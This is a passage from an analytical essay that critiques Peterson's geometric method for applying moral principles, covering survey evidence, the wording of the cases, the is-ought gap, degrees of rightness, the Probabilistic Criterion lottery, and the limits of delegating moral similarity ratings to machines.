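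In the Swedish article, Peterson mentions a survey of 240 philosophers whose similarity ratings were "almost the same" (in translation) as the students'. The principles therefore had roughly the same sizes and positions on the map, which Peterson takes as a sign that the results are not arbitrary. The survey is a useful check because philosophers are unlikely to have learned their ethics from an engineering course. But the article does not include the philosophers' ratings, and two groups can have similar averages even when the members of each group disagree with one another.

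The philosophers also agreed less about which principle to apply. Shea notes that only 41 per cent of them chose sustainability for a climate case that Peterson treats as an *ex ante* paradigm case of that principle. In the book, Peterson suggests that this may be partly because many of the philosophers were American, and Americans tend to be sceptical about climate change. Shea finds it unlikely that professional philosophers would judge the case on that basis.

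Shea's doubt seems justified. A philosopher who fully accepts climate science might still choose fairness, because poor countries will suffer most, or precaution, because the worst outcomes are uncertain. Peterson could test the explanation by comparing the American philosophers with the others. If American scepticism lowers support for sustainability, it should also have done so among the students in Texas.

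### Does the wording give the answer away?

Shrader-Frechette suspects that descriptions that leave out relevant facts, such as those of the greenhouse-gas and German nuclear cases, "predetermine" which principle respondents choose. To the greenhouse-gas case, Shrader-Frechette would add that unchecked warming could cut some poor countries' output by up to 73 per cent by 2100, which threatens their people's self-determination. The facts missing from the nuclear case include heavy subsidies, public opposition and laws that limit the industry's liability to less than 1 per cent of the losses from Chernobyl.

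Several of these claims are contested, however, and a description that included them would also steer respondents. A fairer test would give different respondents different versions of the same case and measure how far the case moves on the map.

The appendix to Verheyen and Peterson's study contains a clearer example of steering, a fracking description that reuses the wording of the autonomy principle. In the description, property owners in Denton felt a loss of "independence, self-governance and freedom", and the same phrase appears in the closing question about whether it was right to restrict these things. A student who had just read the principles could match the case to autonomy by its wording alone.

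The wording does not fully determine the answers, however. In the fracking case, 69 per cent of students in Survey A and 78 per cent in Survey B chose autonomy. The description of Chinese censorship mentions only "freedom", but more students chose autonomy for that case than for fracking (83 and 81 per cent). The carbon dioxide description consists largely of figures for costs and damage, but barely half the students chose cost-benefit.

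The similarity ratings may be more vulnerable. Verheyen and Peterson tried to avoid surface similarities between the two cases for a principle, for example by setting one autonomy case in China and the other in the United States. But both autonomy cases end with a question about restricting people's freedom. Both cost-benefit cases are full of dollar amounts. Both sustainability cases are environmental success stories, copied, except for the last sentence, from a construction company and a trade newsletter. Even without seeing a list of principles, students in Survey B could have paired these cases by vocabulary or topic, so their clustering is weaker evidence for the five principles than it first appears.

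No replication in another country or profession seems to have been published. The closest comparison is *Exploring the relationship between moral intuitions and ethics education*, which collected 1,668 usable survey responses from first-year engineering students in the United States, the Netherlands and China between 2021 and 2024. Those students did not compare Peterson's cases, but the survey shows that researchers can recruit such a sample. Verheyen and Peterson have made their data, materials and scripts public, so repeating their study abroad would be fairly easy. Researchers should rewrite the descriptions first, because the phrase "independence, self-governance and freedom" would give Dutch or Chinese students the same hint that it gave students in Texas.

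## Do averaged judgments have moral authority, and do the borders settle hard cases?

If a survey with better descriptions produced the same map in Texas, Delft and Beijing, we would know how people compare moral cases, but not whether an engineer ought to act on the result. Peterson agrees that these are separate questions. He and Verheyen accept Hume's Law, the thesis that no conclusion about what we ought to do follows from purely descriptive premises. They say they aim to study the moral opinions people hold, and Peterson grants that a majority can be wrong.

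### What the ratings can justify

Verheyen and Peterson still see two indirect uses for the map. One is to check a set of judgments for consistency. Someone who rates two cases as morally similar but applies different principles to them is not treating like cases alike. Similarly, if legal experts think two cases are alike but judges have decided them differently, that may be a reason to question the rulings. The check doesn't require assuming that the ratings are correct. But it doesn't show which of two inconsistent judgments to give up, and people who are consistently wrong pass it, such as a manager who sees every case as alike and settles them all by profit.

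The other use is to extend verdicts from paradigm cases to new ones, which is the main point of the method. Verheyen and Peterson acknowledge that this requires a further premise, that people's similarity judgments are reasonably accurate on average. The step from "is" to "ought" depends entirely on this premise. Low stress does not support it, and neither does a reliability of 0.99, because a group can consistently make the same mistake.

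Shrader-Frechette accuses Peterson of relying on consensus in his book while declining to defend it. Peterson writes that most people probably get the comparisons approximately right most of the time, and that they can "calibrate" their moral judgments against other people's. Yet he says it is "beyond the scope of this work" to decide whether a majority's opinion is a good approximation of the correct one. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone could compare cases well but judge badly what to do in them. But Peterson also promises "warranted moral conclusions" to anyone who compares enough cases. He needs an argument for accuracy to support that promise, so the charge is largely fair.

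Averaging alone cannot show that the judgments have moral authority, because it does not remove errors the whole group shares. Suppose each rating is the sum of the correct value, an error shared by the whole group and an individual error. Averaging over 173 students would shrink individual errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 to about 0.11. But if their course had taught all of them to see two cases as one point too similar, the average would still be wrong by one point, however many students took part.

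In the Swedish article, Peterson suggests a different source of authority. He calls similarity ratings a kind of value judgment and invites anyone who disagrees with the students to make their own comparisons. The user then derives value conclusions from their own value judgments, so there is no gap between "is" and "ought". This is a reasonable defence for a philosopher working through a hard case alone. But it gives nobody a reason to accept the average of other people's ratings, and a machine that serves the public would have to use something like that average.

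*Machine Ethics* raises a related objection to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The paper argues that ethics does not consist in imitating the majority, and that nobody would accept a school curriculum that taught children to imitate it. The objection applies less directly to Peterson's method, because his respondents do not vote on what the car should do. But they do choose the principles and, through their ratings, set the borders, so someone who thinks the majority has drawn a border in the wrong place has much the same complaint.

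### From the right region to the right act

Even perfectly accurate ratings would leave a logical gap. (This argument and the calculations below are not Peterson's or the reviewers'.) According to the last of the book's four steps, which Lokhorst quotes, similarity to paradigm cases "determines what it is right or wrong to do". But each of the five principles states only a necessary condition for an act to be right. For example, the owners of a chemical plant might install every reasonable safeguard and place all the remaining risk on one poor village. If the case lies in the precaution region, the plant meets the only condition that applies, but it does not follow that building it is right.

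Peterson could close the gap by treating the governing principle as sufficient within its own region. Building the plant would then be right however unfair it was. He might answer that a case that unfair would lie in the fairness region. Perhaps it would, but only if respondents had already weighed the unfairness against the danger when they compared the cases.

The wording causes a worse problem when two principles apply. Because Peterson states all five principles as necessary conditions, an act that meets one and fails another is wrong, and cannot be partly right. To allow for partly right acts, he needs principles that can also count in an act's favour.

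### Sharp borders and grey areas

With one paradigm case per principle, every border is sharp. If two paradigm cases are at 0 and 10 on a line, the border is at 5. Nearly identical cases at 4.9 and 5.1 fall under different principles, while cases at 0.1 and 4.9 fall under the same one. This does not strictly violate Aristotle's rule that like cases should be treated alike, because the neighbouring cases are not fully alike, but it is awkward for a method based on that rule.

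The borders between principles are less sharp when each principle has several paradigm cases. Verheyen and Peterson propose drawing a separate tessellation for each combination of paradigm cases, taking one from each principle, so five principles with two paradigm cases each give 32 tessellations. The proportion of tessellations in which a case falls under a principle then roughly measures how far the principle applies to it.

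Case 10 from the Swedish article shows how the measure works. Suppose cases 1 and 9 are paradigm cases of one principle, P, and cases 5 and 7 of another, Q.

| Paradigm cases used | Distance to P's case | Distance to Q's case | Principle that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | Q |
| 1 and 7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | P |
| 9 and 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | Q |
| 9 and 7 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Tie |

If a tie counts as half, P applies to degree 0.375 and Q to degree 0.625. These figures are less precise than they look, because no row has a margin of more than 0.3, and the standard error of such a margin is 0.20 to 0.26, as in the earlier worked example. If Peterson repeated the survey with equally many students, case 10 would come out closer to case 1 than to case 5 roughly one time in four. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of raters, so he would need about 200 raters per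 pair to make a margin of 0.2 twice its standard error.

A case can therefore look grey because it involves a real moral conflict or because too few people rated it. Collecting more ratings helps only with the second problem, and only a real conflict could justify calling an act partly right. The degree to which a principle applies also differs from the degree to which an act is right. If principles P and Q both condemn an act, the act is wrong wherever the case lies between them.

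### Should hard cases go to a lottery?

Peterson holds that an act can be both right and wrong to some degree if it falls where the regions of different principles overlap or exactly on a border between them. The agent may then choose at random, provided that, in the book's words, "each of the conflicting principles gets its due". Shrader-Frechette objects that this dismisses moral conflict instead of assessing it. If fossil-fuel companies appeal to costs and benefits while climate scientists appeal to fairness, sustainability and precaution, why should that make halting climate change even somewhat wrong?

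For Peterson, whether principles clash depends on where the case lies, not on which principle somebody invokes. Shrader-Frechette also argues that the benefits of addressing climate change exceed the costs. If so, inaction is wrong under the cost-benefit principle too, and there is no clash. The objection has more force where the conflict is real. If banning a solvent might prevent cancers but would certainly close factories, people want to know which consideration is stronger, and they cannot learn that from a lottery.

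Peterson has since defended degrees of rightness in *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023), whose main arguments Domosławski (2024) summarizes in a review. In Peterson's surveys, large majorities described some acts as both right and wrong to some degree. Peterson also argues that a moral verdict should reflect every reason that affects it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young man must choose between joining the French resistance and looking after his mother. Even if one option does more good, the reasons for the other remain, and calling the chosen act simply "right" ignores them. Peterson also applies his geometry to conflicts between morality and self-interest. On his account, people compare such a conflict with clear cases in which only one of the two is at stake, and a grey area appears because there are several clear cases on each side.

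Others defend the standard view that acts are either right or wrong. *Rightness, Parsimony, and Consequentialism* (2016) does so partly by answering the charge that this view involves "deontic leaps", or abrupt changes in moral status. Domosławski points out that someone who holds the view can call an act right and also say there was a reason against it. That seems to be enough to account for Sartre's young man, who can do the right thing and still regret how it hurts his mother.

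Peterson's rule for choosing in the grey area, the Probabilistic Criterion, is harder to defend. Under this rule, an agent should choose at random, with probabilities that match the acts' degrees of rightness. If one act is right to degree 0.6 and the other to degree 0.4, the agent should choose the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. Domosławski compares two bets on a die, one that pays a dollar on a roll of 1 to 4 and one that pays a dollar on 5 or 6. Always taking the better bet earns 2/3 of a dollar on average, but choosing each bet in proportion to its expected value earns only 5/9. Peterson could reply that the example assumes we should maximise rightness as we maximise money, which he denies.

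Another of Domosławski's examples does not depend on that assumption. A murderer enters a machine, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out is the same person. If a court faces many such people and punishes some of them at random, it is certain to do wrong, because it will either punish innocent people or release murderers. If it treats them all the same way, it might do no wrong.

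Peterson thinks judges should follow precedent rather than draw lots, so that they treat like cases alike. But the geometric method also rests on the rule that like cases should be treated alike, and it is hard to see why that rule would stop a judge from randomising but not an engineer. Peterson could say that two identical cases are treated alike if both get the same lottery, but that argument would apply equally to two defendants in court.

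In "Dutilitarianism" (2025), Peterson argues for degrees of rightness in another way, which Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory?*, reconstructs. A dutilitarian believes that both consequences and duties make acts right or wrong. Peterson adapts a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. With at least three options, no way of combining the rankings of different moral theories can meet all of these conditions:

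- The combined ranking is complete and consistent.
- The ranking of two acts does not depend on which other acts are available.
- Where all the theories agree on a ranking, the combined theory agrees too.
- No single theory dictates the result.

Peterson gives up completeness because a compromise that includes a dictator is not a compromise. This leaves some acts without a settled status, and he concludes that they are partly right and partly wrong.

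Seidel replies that the combined ranking could match the utilitarian one everywhere while duties still explained why some of the acts were right. That would be a weak compromise, since duties would never change a verdict. Seidel makes a more promising suggestion in a footnote, which is to give up the condition about other available acts instead. Even if Peterson's argument succeeds, the lottery requires a number such as 0.6, which an incomplete ranking does not yield. Peterson answered critics in "The dutilitarian compromise and degrees of rightness" in 2026, but a defence of degrees of rightness would not show that the borders on the map are in the right places.

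### Where the weighing goes

Peterson originally complained that nobody can say clearly what it means to weigh mid-level principles. Shea finds that in Peterson's own discussions the weighing returns "under a variety of new guises". For example, Peterson makes the cost-benefit principle respect rights by using filters that change the description of the case or the list of possible acts, rather than by putting a number on a rights violation, but someone still has to decide which violations are serious enough to filter out.

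The wording of the principles requires further weighing. Shrader-Frechette complains of "weasel words" such as "reasonable" precautions, "non-negligible" threats and "significant" depletion. Even after establishing that a case belongs to the precaution region, an engineer normally has to compare a safeguard's cost with the danger to decide whether the safeguard is reasonable.

Respondents also weigh conflicting duties before their judgments are mapped. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, each of which others can override, and that we must balance them to find out what to do. Verheyen and Peterson admit that their account does not capture this balancing, and that the similarity judgments "describe the situation after the balancing process". In the Swedish article, Peterson had concluded that the method made it possible to balance conflicting principles rigorously.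 The later statement is more modest and more accurate, but it means that respondents do the balancing in their heads, and how they do it is no clearer than before.

A map of the results can still be useful because other people can inspect and dispute it, which is difficult with a doctor's private sense of balance. But the ratings may not come after any balancing, since the survey never asked students to decide what anyone ought to do. A student can see that two cases both involve uncertain dangers without having reached a verdict on either.

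Peterson has also applied the method to a real dispute, over who designed the keel of *Australia II*, the yacht that won the America's Cup in 1983. The rules then required each boat's designer to come from the country the boat represented. Van Oossanen and Peterson (2024) maintain that the Dutch engineer Peter van Oossanen designed the keel, although the Australian Ben Lexcen got the credit. The American and Dutch codes of engineering ethics conflict on the case, and Peterson uses a "moral map" of paradigm cases to resolve the conflict. The case is a favourable one for the method because the analyst has plenty of time and readers can check the comparisons. But the facts come from van Oossanen, who is a party to the dispute, and someone on the Australian side might have described the case in a way that placed it elsewhere on the map.

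### Handing the comparisons to machines

Critics have written mostly about the 2017 book, and there seems to be little published criticism of Peterson's papers on AI alignment. Several of the same problems are worse for machines, however. One is the number of comparisons, which rises from 45 for ten cases to 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Placing one new case requires fewer comparisons, because it has to be compared only with the paradigm cases, of which there are ten if each principle has two. With 80 raters, the sample size at which most of Verheyen and Peterson's maps passed their tests, that is 800 ratings, or about six hours of work at the students' pace.

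Shrader-Frechette reports that Peterson's book suggests "delegating this task to machines" in the long run. Shea doubts that the principles are ready for such algorithmic use. Obtaining the ratings, at least, is becoming easier. In *Cheaper Spaces*, Moullec and Douven (2024) tested ready-made semantic vector spaces, which represent each item as a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. They found that some of these spaces approximate human similarity judgments quickly and cheaply. They also warn that neural networks trained on human similarity ratings have not generalised far beyond their training data. Alternatively, a language model could rate thousands of pairs itself.

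But cases that are similar in meaning can differ morally. The Challenger launch and the SpaceX launchpad are both about rockets, yet most students chose precaution for one and fairness for the other. Even if a machine learned to estimate moral similarity, the accuracy premise would have to hold both for the machine's approximation of people's judgments and for people's approximation of the moral truth. Engineers can measure only how well the machine matches people. Any measure of alignment that uses human ratings as its standard has this limit, because a machine can get a perfect score by reproducing the raters' shared mistakes.

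A machine also has to start with sensor readings or a user's request instead of a prepared description of 100 to 200 words, so somebody must decide which facts count. If adding the cost of a delay could move the Challenger case towards the cost-benefit region, a designer could bring a case under a more convenient principle by choosing which facts to include, without changing any border.

Values also change. *Ex post* paradigm cases move when people apply the principles differently, so a machine would need updating. Peterson addressed changing values in a 2023 article on energy systems, which proposes an "Expected Center of Gravity Principle". But predicting where people's judgments will move doesn't show whether they will improve. If people in a country with a censored internet gradually stop minding the censorship, an updated map would include their new attitude whether or not it was better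 than the old one.

The lottery is also more troubling for machines. Domosławski considers a case in which saving a child is right to degree 0.99, because there is a weak reason against it. Someone following the Probabilistic Criterion would save the child 99 per cent of the time. One person will rarely face such a choice, but a system that faced it a million times would, by design, leave about 10,000 children to die. Designers would do better to have machines always choose an act that is at least as right as every alternative, a rule Peterson rejects.
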